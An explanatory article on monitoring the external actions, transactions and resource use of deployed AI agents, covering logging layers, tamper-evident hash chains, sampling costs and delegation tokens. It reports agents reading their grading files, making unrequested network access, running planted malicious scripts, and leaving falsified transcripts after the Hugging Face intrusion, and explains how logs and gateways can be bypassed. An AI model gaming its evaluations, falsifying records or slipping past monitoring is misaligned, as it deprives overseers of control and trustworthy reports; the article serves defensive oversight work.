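# Monitoring the external actions and resource use of deployed AI agents

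## What agents do outside their own systems, and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so it can carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. If someone asks about the price of a flight, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, log in to an account and buy the ticket. The purchase is an external action because it reaches a system that the agent's operator does not run. Monitoring external actions means recording them, establishing which agent took them and on whose behalf, and noticing any that should not have happened. This is harder than ordinary software logging, partly because the evidence is split among several organisations.

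Agents increasingly use tools that change something, by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and found that tools of this kind grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Payment tools grew faster still. *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where Stein works, reports that the number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

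People also manually approve fewer steps as they get used to an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that new users of its programming agent Claude Code let it work without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them were evidently still watching.

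### How an agent acts

The model itself only produces text. Software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, sends the model a task and a list of tools. When the reply names a tool and the details to use it with, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop goes on until the model gives a final answer or the software hits a limit. One execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish, is a run. (Some sources count every run as a separate agent, which makes their totals look larger.)

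What an agent can do depends on its tools and on whose systems its credentials let it use. Credentials are secrets, such as passwords, keys or tokens, that give their holder access to a system. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive tool, supplies a browser and a login, or lets it run code with an access token.

An imaginary market-research company has 200 research agents that complete 10,000 runs a day. They browse, call outside services, buy datasets and rent computing time. An analyst asks one of them how the prices of used electric vans have moved in four countries since 2023. The model writes a search query, the software runs the search, and the model picks pages to open: a national statistics office, then three vehicle marketplaces. One marketplace refuses the connection, so the agent tries a dealers' association instead. A data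 vendor offers a full price history for $40. The agent opens an account in the company's name, pays with the company's card and downloads the file. The file is large, so the agent rents a machine from a cloud provider for two hours at $3 an hour, fits a price trend and writes its summary.

The analyst sees the summary, but outside the company the run has left requests in the logs of half a dozen websites, a new customer account, a card charge, a licence whose terms nobody at the company has read, and a rented machine that keeps incurring charges if the agent did not release it.

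Nobody could follow all of this by hand. If a run takes 40 tool calls, the company's agents make 400,000 a day, and checking each for ten seconds would occupy about 140 people on eight-hour shifts. Most calls would not be worth checking. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, the research company's agents would still take 3,200 irreversible actions a day. Close to half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, though, and agents that buy things may well take irreversible actions more often.

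The company has three kinds of activity to monitor. Interactions with outside systems include fetching a table from the statistics office or submitting an enquiry form on a dealer's site. Transactions move money or commit the company to something, such as buying the price history or starting a monthly subscription. Resource consumption covers hours on the rented machine and tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure and bill for the use of their models. A single step, such as renting the machine, can belong to all three. The categories are useful mainly because their records are in different places: web server logs for interactions, payment ledgers for transactions, and usage meters for resource consumption.

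### Who sees what

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the now familiar framing of who can see these traces. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It puts the deployer, the organisation that operates the agent, at the centre because every input and output passes through the deployer, even if it chooses not to store them. A tool provider sees only the calls to its own service. The table extends this scheme to the research company's case.

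| Observer | Sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trained the model) | Each request to its model and each reply, including the tool calls the model proposes | Whether a call went ahead; which requests belong to one run |
| Deployer (the research company) | Everything its agents receive and send, if it keeps the records; its own bills | What an outside system does after a request arrives |
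| Cloud provider | Machines, hours and network traffic for each account | The task; whether an agent or a person ordered the machine |
| Tool provider | Calls to its own tool and the credential behind them | The rest of the run |
| Payment provider | Payer, payee, amount and time | The instruction behind the payment; the run that made it |
| Receiving website | Network address, pages requested, anything typed into a form | Whether the visitor is an agent, and whose |
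| Public authority | Published documents, tool downloads, whatever companies report or courts compel | Day-to-day use; incidents that nobody reports |

A model's developer sees only part of what agents built on it do. Anthropic cannot reliably group the requests that customers' software sends to its models into sessions. It cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place, and an agent that looks unsupervised to Anthropic may have a human reviewer later in the process. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, which uses the same models, because it runs the software around them. A developer may see nothing when other people download its model and run it on their own hardware.

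Websites may be unable to tell that a visitor is an AI agent. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The developers of seven agents publish a stable browser label and network addresses that a site can use to recognise the agent. Six agents look much like an ordinary Chrome user, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so that a site can verify where they came from. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. The statistics office in the example may therefore have recorded the van-price run as a visit by a person.

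Authorities have less direct information than deployers. Stein's method, which the UK AI Security Institute used in a joint project with the Bank of England, counts downloads of agent payment tools. The counts can show that the tools are spreading, and roughly where, but not whether any agent calls them. Other information reaches authorities after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI will let four outside evaluators use some of its internal resources, including monitoring systems. That would give the evaluators a view much closer to a deployer's than download counts can, though on terms that OpenAI has negotiated.

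The table does not cover cases where two companies' agents deal with each other. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that in such cases "half of what's happening is on someone else's system", and that good tools for watching the whole exchange do not yet exist.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assess three measures that would make agents' external actions more visible. One is an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's outputs, such as a header on a web request, that lets the recipient know an agent is involved and perhaps which one. Its designer must decide which outputs carry the mark, who may read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is present. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model and the agent's permissions, user and deployer. If victims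 of a scam report an agent's transactions, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's behaviour as it happens and can block an action or pause the run. It doesn't have to store any data, which matters to business customers whose contracts prohibit logging. But it catches only what it can recognise on the spot, such as a breached spending cap or a leaked password. Some problems also can't be detected by watching a single agent. For example, thousands of agents moving money between accounts in the same minute could overload a bank, even though each transfer is routine.

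Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later study. Of the three measures, only logs help with harm that nobody recognised at the time, so Chan and colleagues point out that they may have to be kept long after the agent is gone. They want both deployers and tool providers to keep logs. The deployer's log may better show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the provider's may show more of the tool's own effects. More detailed logs cost more to keep and analyse, and they reveal more about the agent's user.

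All three measures depend on the deployer being willing to apply them. Someone who runs an agent on their own machine can leave them out, as a malicious user presumably would. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could question customers who run agents on a very large scale, and that tool providers such as banks could turn away agents without identifiers. They don't recommend putting any of this into use immediately, because the same arrangements would let a company or a government watch people through their agents.

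### How much monitoring exists in 2026

The available evidence suggests that users can see less of what agents do than regulators tend to assume. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, ten give users a detailed trace of actions and visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit. These counts rest on public documents and a few replies from developers, so they miss any monitoring that companies don't describe. They are probably a fair guide to what a customer can find out before buying.

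Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that no mature way yet exists to monitor the number of agents now at work. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every model call and reasoning step would cost too much, and the record is split among several parties that do not share data. Each alert also needs a reviewer who can tell a defensible judgement about a client from a discriminatory one. The article is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, but a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff is consistent with its argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that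 a different team was responsible for it. The survey comes from Splunk, a Cisco business that sells monitoring software and has an interest in such findings, although new software would not settle which team is responsible for monitoring.

Confining agents, with fewer tools and a sealed environment, does not remove the need to watch them. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that confinement matters, but it protects only against failures that somebody has predicted. It also would not work for the research company, which needs agents that can browse and buy.

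The most elaborate monitoring in these sources is inside OpenAI, which described it after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of checks on internal traffic that starts with probes, which read signals from inside the model, continues with an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, and ends with human responders. A second system, Control Room, gives every research job its own identifier. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explains that the infrastructure that serves the models checks this identifier whenever a job asks for output, and can cut the job off within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A job may be a whole evaluation or training experiment, so the identifier does not necessarily single out one run. OpenAI can do this because it trained the models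 and controls the infrastructure that serves them to its researchers. The research company rents its models, machines and most of its tools from others, so it has to base its monitoring on what passes through its own systems.

### The questions a monitoring system must answer

Suppose that three weeks after the van-price run, the data vendor writes to complain that someone using the company's account downloaded files the licence does not cover.

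The company has to find out what happened, which requires a detailed log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The company also needs to know which run was responsible. If all 200 agents now share the vendor account, they may have completed some 200,000 runs since the purchase, and the model's name does not narrow the search. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for identifiers that distinguish individual instances of the same agent.

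Whom the agent was acting for is a separate question, because the analyst may have been working for a client, and it is possible that neither of them asked for those files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a record that connects the original request to the permissions in force, the tool call and the data it touched. The costs are also split across three bills, one for the $40 dataset, one for the $6 machine and one for the model tokens, and none of them links its charge to the work on vans.

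Other runs may have used the same account, card or rented machine, and the vendor's complaint may concern one download out of hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents, responsible for keeping records coherent across agents and organisations. Here the operator is the research company. It can start with the account name, the only detail the vendor could supply, and look for every other run that used it.

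## Recording actions in a form that can be trusted

When the research company searches its records for the vendor account, it finds only the runs whose records mention that account. Whether a run's records mention it depends on where software recorded the agent's actions. This can happen in four places: in the agent's own program, at a checkpoint in front of its tools, in the operating system of the machine it uses, and at the point where traffic leaves the company's network.

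| Place | Captures | Misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript (the agent software's own record of a run) | Messages, tool calls, results, and reasoning if the model's provider reveals it | Whatever a program does once the agent has started it | Anyone who controls the agent's software, including an agent that can write to the folder where the record sits |
| Tool gateway (a checkpoint through which tool calls pass) | Each call with its details, the credential behind it, and whether the gateway allowed it | Actions that take another route; the inner workings of a tool | The gateway's administrators |
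| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, addresses contacted | The reason for an action; anything on a machine without the recorder | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, including an agent that gains them |
| Network boundary | Hosts contacted, times, amounts of data | Local files; the contents of encrypted traffic; often, which run was responsible | Network administrators, or the cloud provider |

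### One command, three hosts

Suppose the run behind the vendor's complaint was a routine update of the van prices. The agent ran a script that somebody at the company had written months earlier. The script fetched a table from the statistics office, then logged in to the data vendor with a key stored in a file and downloaded prices for twelve countries, although the licence covers four. Finally, it uploaded the merged result to a public file-sharing site so that the analyst could open it from a link. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case with a similar ending. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only local files, but a fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file host.

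The transcript contains one command, a success code and the words "table updated". A search of the transcript for the vendor account finds nothing, because the script read the account's key from a file and the agent never typed it.

The tool gateway adds the run's identifier, the agent's credential, the rule that permitted the command and its duration of 48 seconds. Its log still has only one entry, because the agent made only one call. The three hosts would appear there only if the company had blocked every other outbound route, so that the script also had to use the gateway.

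The operating system's log shows the script starting two download programs, opening the key file, connecting to three network addresses and writing fourteen new files. These entries are enough to link the run to the vendor. The log doesn't record why the script did any of this, and it identifies the hosts only by number.

The firewall at the network boundary records the names of the outside sites and the amount of data exchanged with each: 2 MB in from the statistics office, 310 MB in from the vendor, and 45 MB out to the file-sharing site. Encryption hides the key and the file names from the firewall. If all 200 agents share one outgoing address, the firewall log does not identify the run either, and the company has to match times and connection details against the operating system's log. If the agent had run the script on a rented machine without a recorder, the company's own logs would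 contain only one connection, to that machine.

### The fields of a usable record

The company can now assemble one record for each external action. For one of the vendor downloads it might read as follows.

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:02:31 UTC | The recorder's clock, not the agent's |
| Run identifier | run-48213 | The software that launches runs |
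| Parent run | run-48190, which assigned the update | The same software |
| Credential | Vendor key 02 | The key file the script opened |
| Action | Download | Operating system and network logs |
| Target | Data vendor; file of Portuguese prices, with a fingerprint of its contents | Operating system and network logs |
| Authorisation | Permission G-117, which covers four other countries | The system that issues permissions |
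| Result | Completed, 26 MB received | Network log |

The target field should include the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a current draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but leaves those details out. A log could therefore satisfy the draft even if it recorded "send email" without an address.

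The authorisation field should refer to a permission that some other system issued. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm's agent emails a document to the press after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The agent's interface logged the click, but the firm's authorisation server had issued no permission to send that document to that recipient. The click is evidence of an event in the interface, which was not enough to authorise the email under the firm's policy.

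The law will not determine the format of these records soon. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao notes, it does not specify which records would settle a particular question.

### Watching system calls from outside the agent

Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to record the activity that the transcript leaves out. It records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a host. For each run, a controlling program starts a small virtual machine from the same image. Inside it, a manager program installs what the task needs, turns on monitoring only while the agent runs, and gathers the logs for the controlling program to copy out. Linux's audit system logs the calls made by the agent and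 every process it starts, and a network monitor supplies the host names. To keep the logs manageable, AgentSpy skips very frequent calls that name no file, host or program, such as those that manage memory.

The logs stay inside the virtual machine until the run ends, so an agent that gained administrator rights there could in principle alter them before then. The tool's security analysis assumes that the host's operating system and the agent's software are benign, and checks for harm from the instructions and scripts an agent picks up.

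AgentSpy condenses each run into a star-shaped graph, with the run at the centre and a line to every command, file and host it used. Each line is labelled with a count. In one run that checked citations, the transcript showed a single piece of code, while the graph showed 35 connections to the Crossref database, made to look up seven titles. The graph omits the order of events and the process responsible for each, so an investigator would have to recover these from the raw log. Omitting them makes runs easy to compare, because process numbers change from run to run while files and hosts keep their names.

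The comparison uses proportions. For each kind of resource, AgentSpy divides every count by the total to get a share p, and then calculates

similarity(a, b) = Σ min(p_a, p_b) / Σ max(p_a, p_b)

over all resources that either run used. If one run contacts Crossref ten times and another database twice, and a second run contacts them twenty and four times, the shares match and the similarity is 1. A third run that splits its connections evenly between the two scores 0.5 against either.

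To test the measure, Bühler and colleagues gave three models 77 tasks, three times each, all in the same agent software. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of three runs of one task were more similar than sets that mixed in runs of another task. The test was fairly easy because they compared each task with the one whose instructions differed most. The result supports using the graph to detect a run that did something quite different from earlier runs, but it is weaker evidence that the graph would pick up a small deviation.

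Manual inspection also showed what checking results alone can miss. Two of the authors independently read AgentSpy's reports on the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 (18%), at least one run did something unrelated to the task. Eight of these involved network access that nobody had requested, and in six the agent read the files used to grade it. In 15 of the 88, the agent reached its result without using some or all of the guidance supplied with the task. The two authors flagged unrelated activity in 11 of 27 combinations for DeepSeek's model and 2 of 40 for OpenAI's. "Unrelated" is a broad label, however. In one flagged run, the agent searched DuckDuckGo for citations it could not find elsewhere, which might be considered reasonable initiative.

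For security, AgentSpy applies fixed rules to single system calls. An alert follows if a process

- reads credentials or other secrets,
- changes or deletes files outside the agent's workspace,
- runs a program from an untrusted location or gains extra privileges, or
- contacts a host that is not on the task's list of permitted hosts.

No AI model interprets the log, so the same calls always produce the same alerts. Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five malicious scripts, each carrying out a different kind of attack, hidden in the helper files of otherwise ordinary tasks. They ran each task five times with an instruction that led the agent to the script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs and in none of the other 32.

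All four misses came from one script, which added a hostile destination to the settings of Git, a system for sharing code, in the agent's own workspace. No rule covers that setting, which would cause harm only if the agent later sent code to the destination. The 78% detection rate therefore comes from five scripts. The rules caught four of them every time and never caught the fifth, so a different set of attacks could give a very different figure. In the van-price example, the rules would flag the upload to the file-sharing site but allow the unlicensed downloads, because the vendor is a permitted host. The log would still contain the downloads.

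This kind of recording also has a wider problem with effects that occur after a run has ended. If an agent schedules a program to start the next day, the operating system launches it, so it does not descend from the agent's process. *AgentSight* (2025) describes an earlier recorder that reads an agent's exchanges with its model on the machine itself, where they are unencrypted, and pairs them with system calls. This supplies some of the missing reasons for the agent's actions, but the recorder follows only the agent's own processes. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead attach a label to each exchange with the model and pass it on to any file the agent writes, so that a program that opens the file later inherits the label. They demonstrated this in two case studies but have not measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost.

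### Recording in the framework and at the gateway

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, put the recorder inside the agent's software. Their engine, A2E, hooks into the points where the software calls the model or starts a tool. For each operation it writes a "span", which has a start, an end, a status and a link to the operation that led to it. A list of system calls lacks these links. Spans also show how a run failed. Two agents with the same model both failed to get an old program working, so they would receive the same pass-or-fail score. A2E's spans showed that one had inspected the code with six commands and stopped, while the other had repaired, built and installed the program but run out of time before the final tests.

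Wang and colleagues designed A2E to compare nine agent frameworks on 23 benchmarks, and it is better suited to that than to catching misconduct. It would record the van-price script as one span, much as the script appears in the transcript as one command. Its hooks also run inside the software they observe, so anyone who controls that software can interfere with them.

With a recorder at the gateway, a system can also require each action to be recorded before it happens. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent can only request actions. A gateway allows or refuses each request and signs the decision. A separate component, the effector, holds the only credentials that can carry actions out. Before using them, it must send the event to a recorder and wait for confirmation. Every action that needs those credentials therefore has an entry before it takes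 effect, and refused requests leave entries too.

Rhodes and Kang, who work at the company AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype by skipping the gateway or by changing, reordering and deleting entries, with 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. The prototype's checks rejected every altered record. Rhodes and Kang say that this result follows from the construction and is not evidence of security against a capable attacker. The guarantee depends on only the effector holding the credentials. In the van-price run, a working vendor key was stored in a file, so the script could bypass the gateway, which would have left the log unaltered but incomplete.

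The research company should probably begin with that key. If the gateway holds the keys to paid accounts, no script can use one without leaving a log entry. AgentSpy's kind of recording is worth adding on machines where agents run code, because scripts there can still reach any site that doesn't need a key. A2E's spans help to explain a run after the other logs have shown that it needs investigating.

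### How a log exposes later changes

Somebody could edit any of these records. A tamper-evident log lets others detect an edit, though it does not prevent one. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain. The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents.

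A toy hash shows the mechanism. Each entry's hash is the last two digits of the sum of its amount in dollars and 7 times the previous hash, with 11 as the previous hash for the first entry. Suppose a run spends $40 on a dataset, $60 on a rented machine that nobody switched off overnight, and $15 on a second dataset. Someone later changes the $60 to $6 to hide the waste.

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after the change | Recalculated hash |
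|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 17 | $40 | 17 |
| 2 | $60 | 79 | $6 | 25 |
| 3 | $15 | 68 | $15 | 90 |

If the culprit changes only the amount, a checker who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 25, while the log has 79. If the culprit corrects that hash too, the hash of entry 3 recalculates as 90, while the log has 68. The culprit can then change the 68 to 90, which makes the chain consistent again. But if an outside party kept a copy of the latest hash when it was 68, the copy won't match the 90 at the end of the rewritten chain.

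A real log hashes the whole entry with a function such as SHA-256, which has far too many possible values for anyone to find a different entry with the same hash by trial and error. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a system in which each entry also has a sequence number. A checking program reports the first break in the chain and whether it comes from a gap in the numbers, a wrong link or an altered entry. The entry's hash covers a fingerprint of sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the operator can delete the content later without breaking the chain.

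The last step, which operators are most likely to skip, is to send the latest hash to an outside party, perhaps an auditor or a public time-stamping service, and to do so often. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs the log within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator. If the research company sends the hash once an hour, somebody inside can still rewrite the entries made since the last transfer. At 400,000 tool calls a day, that could be nearly 17,000 entries.

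Checking a chain means recalculating it from the start, which is slow for a long log. A Merkle tree shortens the work. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the company can prove that C belongs to the log by handing over C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker calculates a root from these and compares it with the root that the outside party holds. For a day's 400,000 entries, 19 hashes are enough to prove that one entry belongs. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof, and notes that the public logs of websites' security certificates use the same structure. In a dispute, the company could also show the vendor one entry and prove it genuine without revealing its other customers'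 business.

### Entries that were false from the start

These checks cannot show whether an entry was correct when it was logged. If the machine had cost $90 and the software logged $60, every hash would still match. The checks also cannot detect a missing entry. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, the firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed and chained log lists only three and passes every test. Zhao proves that no check on the signed entries and the hash held by an outsider can, by itself, reveal an omitted action, because the omission changes neither. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

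This matters more for agents than for most software, since an agent's own words make up much of its record, and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 left behind falsified transcripts. The remedy is a second record that the agent's software does not write. *Hearsay* (2026) places one where the software calls the model, and logs every request and reply. A program then compares the two records. Anything only in the outside log is an omission from the agent's record, and anything only in the agent's record is a fabrication or a rewrite. In Zhao's experiment, a hash chain that the agent's software kept over its own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log exposed all 28. A program has to do the comparing, because people who received the outside log answered questions about the runs no better than before.

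The outside log has the same weakness, because an entry proves only that the agent wrote it, not that it is true. Bills, delivery records and the vendor's own download log are better evidence because they record the effects of the agent's actions. The research company could ask the vendor for the times and network addresses of the disputed downloads and check them against its firewall log.

Such comparisons are often inconclusive. Under the rules Zhao proposes, one well-documented violation refutes a claim such as "a person approves every external email", provided the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records include every external email. If a storage fault has destroyed an hour of the approval log, an auditor cannot classify an email from that hour without a visible approval as compliant or as a violation, and should report it as undecidable and name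 the missing log.

### What full logging costs, and what sampling loses

Recording slows agents down very little. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution. If each of the 40 calls in a research run added that delay, the run would take a tenth of a second longer. Bao and colleagues measured 4.5% to 8.0% extra time on three programming tasks, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

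Storage is also cheap. Eight entries in Rhodes and Kang's format compress to about 1.1 KB, so 10,000 such runs a day take up 330 MB over 30 days. The research company also has 10,000 runs a day, but each makes 40 calls. With two entries per call, one for the decision and one for the action, it would need about 3.3 GB for the same period. Rhodes and Kang estimate that the contents, such as retrieved pages and tool replies, can add ten to a hundred times as much. Even 330 GB would cost only about $10 a month to store, at three cents per gigabyte.

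Logging system calls adds more data. One of Bao and colleagues' case studies produced 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model. At that rate, the company would collect some 13 million entries a day, or about 5 GB before compression. Agents that build software could produce many times that.

Reviewing the records is the main expense. If there are 10,000 runs a day, each with a 50,000-token transcript, an AI reviewer that costs $1 per million tokens would cost $500 a day to review them all. A stronger reviewer could cost ten times as much, and having people check what it flags would add to that. Full records also contain clients' names, passwords and purchased data, which raises retention and privacy questions that a later section covers. Cost and privacy are both reasons to review, and perhaps to keep, only a sample of the records.

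A sample is enough for monitoring common behaviour. If the company picks 1% of runs at random, it gets 100 a day, and behaviour that occurs in one run in twenty will appear about 150 times a month. The same sample is close to useless for rare harm. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, which is one a day, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that a month's sample contains none of the 30 harmful runs. If none of the 3,000 runs sampled that month is harmful, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 1,000 is harmful, which still allows ten a day.

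Sampling is even more likely to miss harm that is spread over several runs. If three runs each did part of the work, a 1% sample of runs has a one-in-a-million chance of including all three. Sampling 1% of individual actions instead would capture part of about a third of the runs, usually a single action, and almost no run in full.

Since the short records cost so little, the company should keep them for every action and use sampling only to decide which contents to keep and which records to read. It can always keep the contents for payments, new accounts, refused requests and hosts that no earlier run has contacted, and add a random selection of the rest as a check on those choices. The software that makes the selection has to use the operating system and network logs as well as the transcript, because the van-price run looked like a routine command in the transcript. The company should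 also wait before it discards anything. The vendor's letter arrived three weeks after the purchase, so a rule that deleted most of the contents after seven days would have removed most of the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

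## Tying each action to an agent and a responsible party

The data vendor knew where to send its complaint because the downloads went through the research company's account. The same script also contacted the statistics office, which has no account to link the requests to the company. Suppose a fault makes the script request one table 20 times a second, and the office wants someone to stop it. The office's log shows a browser label, which any program can set to anything, and a network address that belongs to a cloud provider.

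### Four things an identifier can name

Even a truthful label naming the AI model would not help much. The office could write to the model's developer, but thousands of other companies may use the same model. The script's requests also go straight from the company's machine to the office, so the developer has no record of them.

An identifier can name the model, the deployed product, the run or the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for), and each is useful for a different purpose.

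| The identifier names | In this case | What the statistics office could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A large developer's current model | Look up the model's known weaknesses |
| The deployed product | The research company's price-research agent | Write to the company, or limit requests from all its agents |
| The run | run-48213 | Ask the company to stop this run and keep its records |
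| The principal | The analyst, or the client who ordered the work | Pursue whoever answers for the request, if it comes to a legal claim |

The office mainly needs to know the product and a working contact address, because the company can stop the script. A run identifier would let the company find the right run without searching all 10,000 from that day. The company should know who the principal is, but the office will rarely need that information.

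A run number such as run-48213 identifies an agent only within the company that assigned it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls this a local identifier and contrasts it with a global identifier, which anyone on the internet can use to refer to the agent. The company can give outsiders a global identifier and keep a list of the run numbers that correspond to it.

### How authority passes from a person to an agent

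Agents often act through a user's login, so the service they use cannot tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and argues that delegation should replace it. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and proves whom it is acting for and what that person has permitted. Delegation usually relies on OAuth 2.1, a framework in which a user approves certain kinds of access. An authorisation server then issues a token, a credential that covers only that access and expires after a set time.

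Permission G-117, from the record in the previous section, covers van prices for four countries. Suppose the company had passed this permission down to the run as a chain of signed tokens.

| Step | From | To | What the token permits or the request asks for | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst | run-48190, which plans the update | Download prices for Germany, France, Italy and Spain | Expires 12:00 |
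| 2 | run-48190 | run-48213, which carries out part of it | Download prices for Germany and France | Expires 10:30 |
| 3 | run-48213 | Data vendor | Requests the file of Portuguese prices | Sent 10:02 |

The vendor's server checks that both signatures are genuine and that run-48190, which issued the second token, is the holder of the first. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of actions the two tokens permit, and T₁ and T₂ are their expiry times, the server also requires

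S₂ ⊆ S₁, T₂ ≤ T₁, and a request that lies in S₂ and arrives before T₂.

The tokens pass the first two tests, but Portugal is not in S₂, so the vendor refuses the request. If run-48190 had added Portugal to the second token, S₂ would no longer be a subset of S₁, and the vendor would reject the whole chain. A request for the French file would succeed, and the vendor could log the analyst and both runs with the request.

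In the actual run, the script used a key that all 200 agents share. The vendor saw the company's account, the shared key and a request for Portuguese prices. Attribution failed at step 3 because the request contained nothing that identified run-48213 or the analyst. The vendor's server also had no information about the limit to four countries. If the vendor cancels the shared key to stop the problem, all 200 agents lose access, whereas cancelling the second token would stop only run-48213. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called VERA that cancels one link in this way. An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as another valid chain leads to it.

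Few services could check such a chain today. South finds that OAuth 2.1 works well within one organisation but may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work long after the user has left, or serve several users at once. Agents that hand tasks to sub-agents also lack a clear way to narrow permissions at each step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted way to connect models to tools, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise only broad permissions. A broad permission such as "download files" would have allowed the Portuguese request.

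MCP also leaves a gap between the connector and the final service. The agent identifies itself to the connector, which then logs in to the service, often through custom code. If the connector uses one account for everybody, the service can again identify only that account.

The first step is also difficult because a person who forwards a long email thread to an agent and asks it to "sort this out" has not stated what the agent may do, so somebody has to turn the request into a permission. If approving each run took 15 seconds, the research company's 10,000 daily runs would occupy about five people full time, and South expects people who face thousands of such requests to approve them by reflex. The alternative is to approve broad permissions in advance, which gives many runs more access than they need. The company could approve routine downloads by policy and reserve individual approval for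 new accounts and for payments, which have their own authorisation schemes.

### Signing web requests

An agent that operates a website through a browser doesn't present a delegation token, and public sites such as the statistics office's don't request one. Site operators can still identify the sender if the sender signs its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol for this, generally known as Web Bot Auth. The research company would use it as follows.

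1. The company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature over the site's name, the directory's address, a fingerprint of the key, and the times at which the signature was made and expires.
3. The statistics office's server fetches the directory, finds the key with that fingerprint and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

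Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes this check. The office can then count, limit or block requests from that domain, even if the company's network addresses change. If the server cannot reach the directory and has no copy of it, it should treat the request as unverified rather than invalid.

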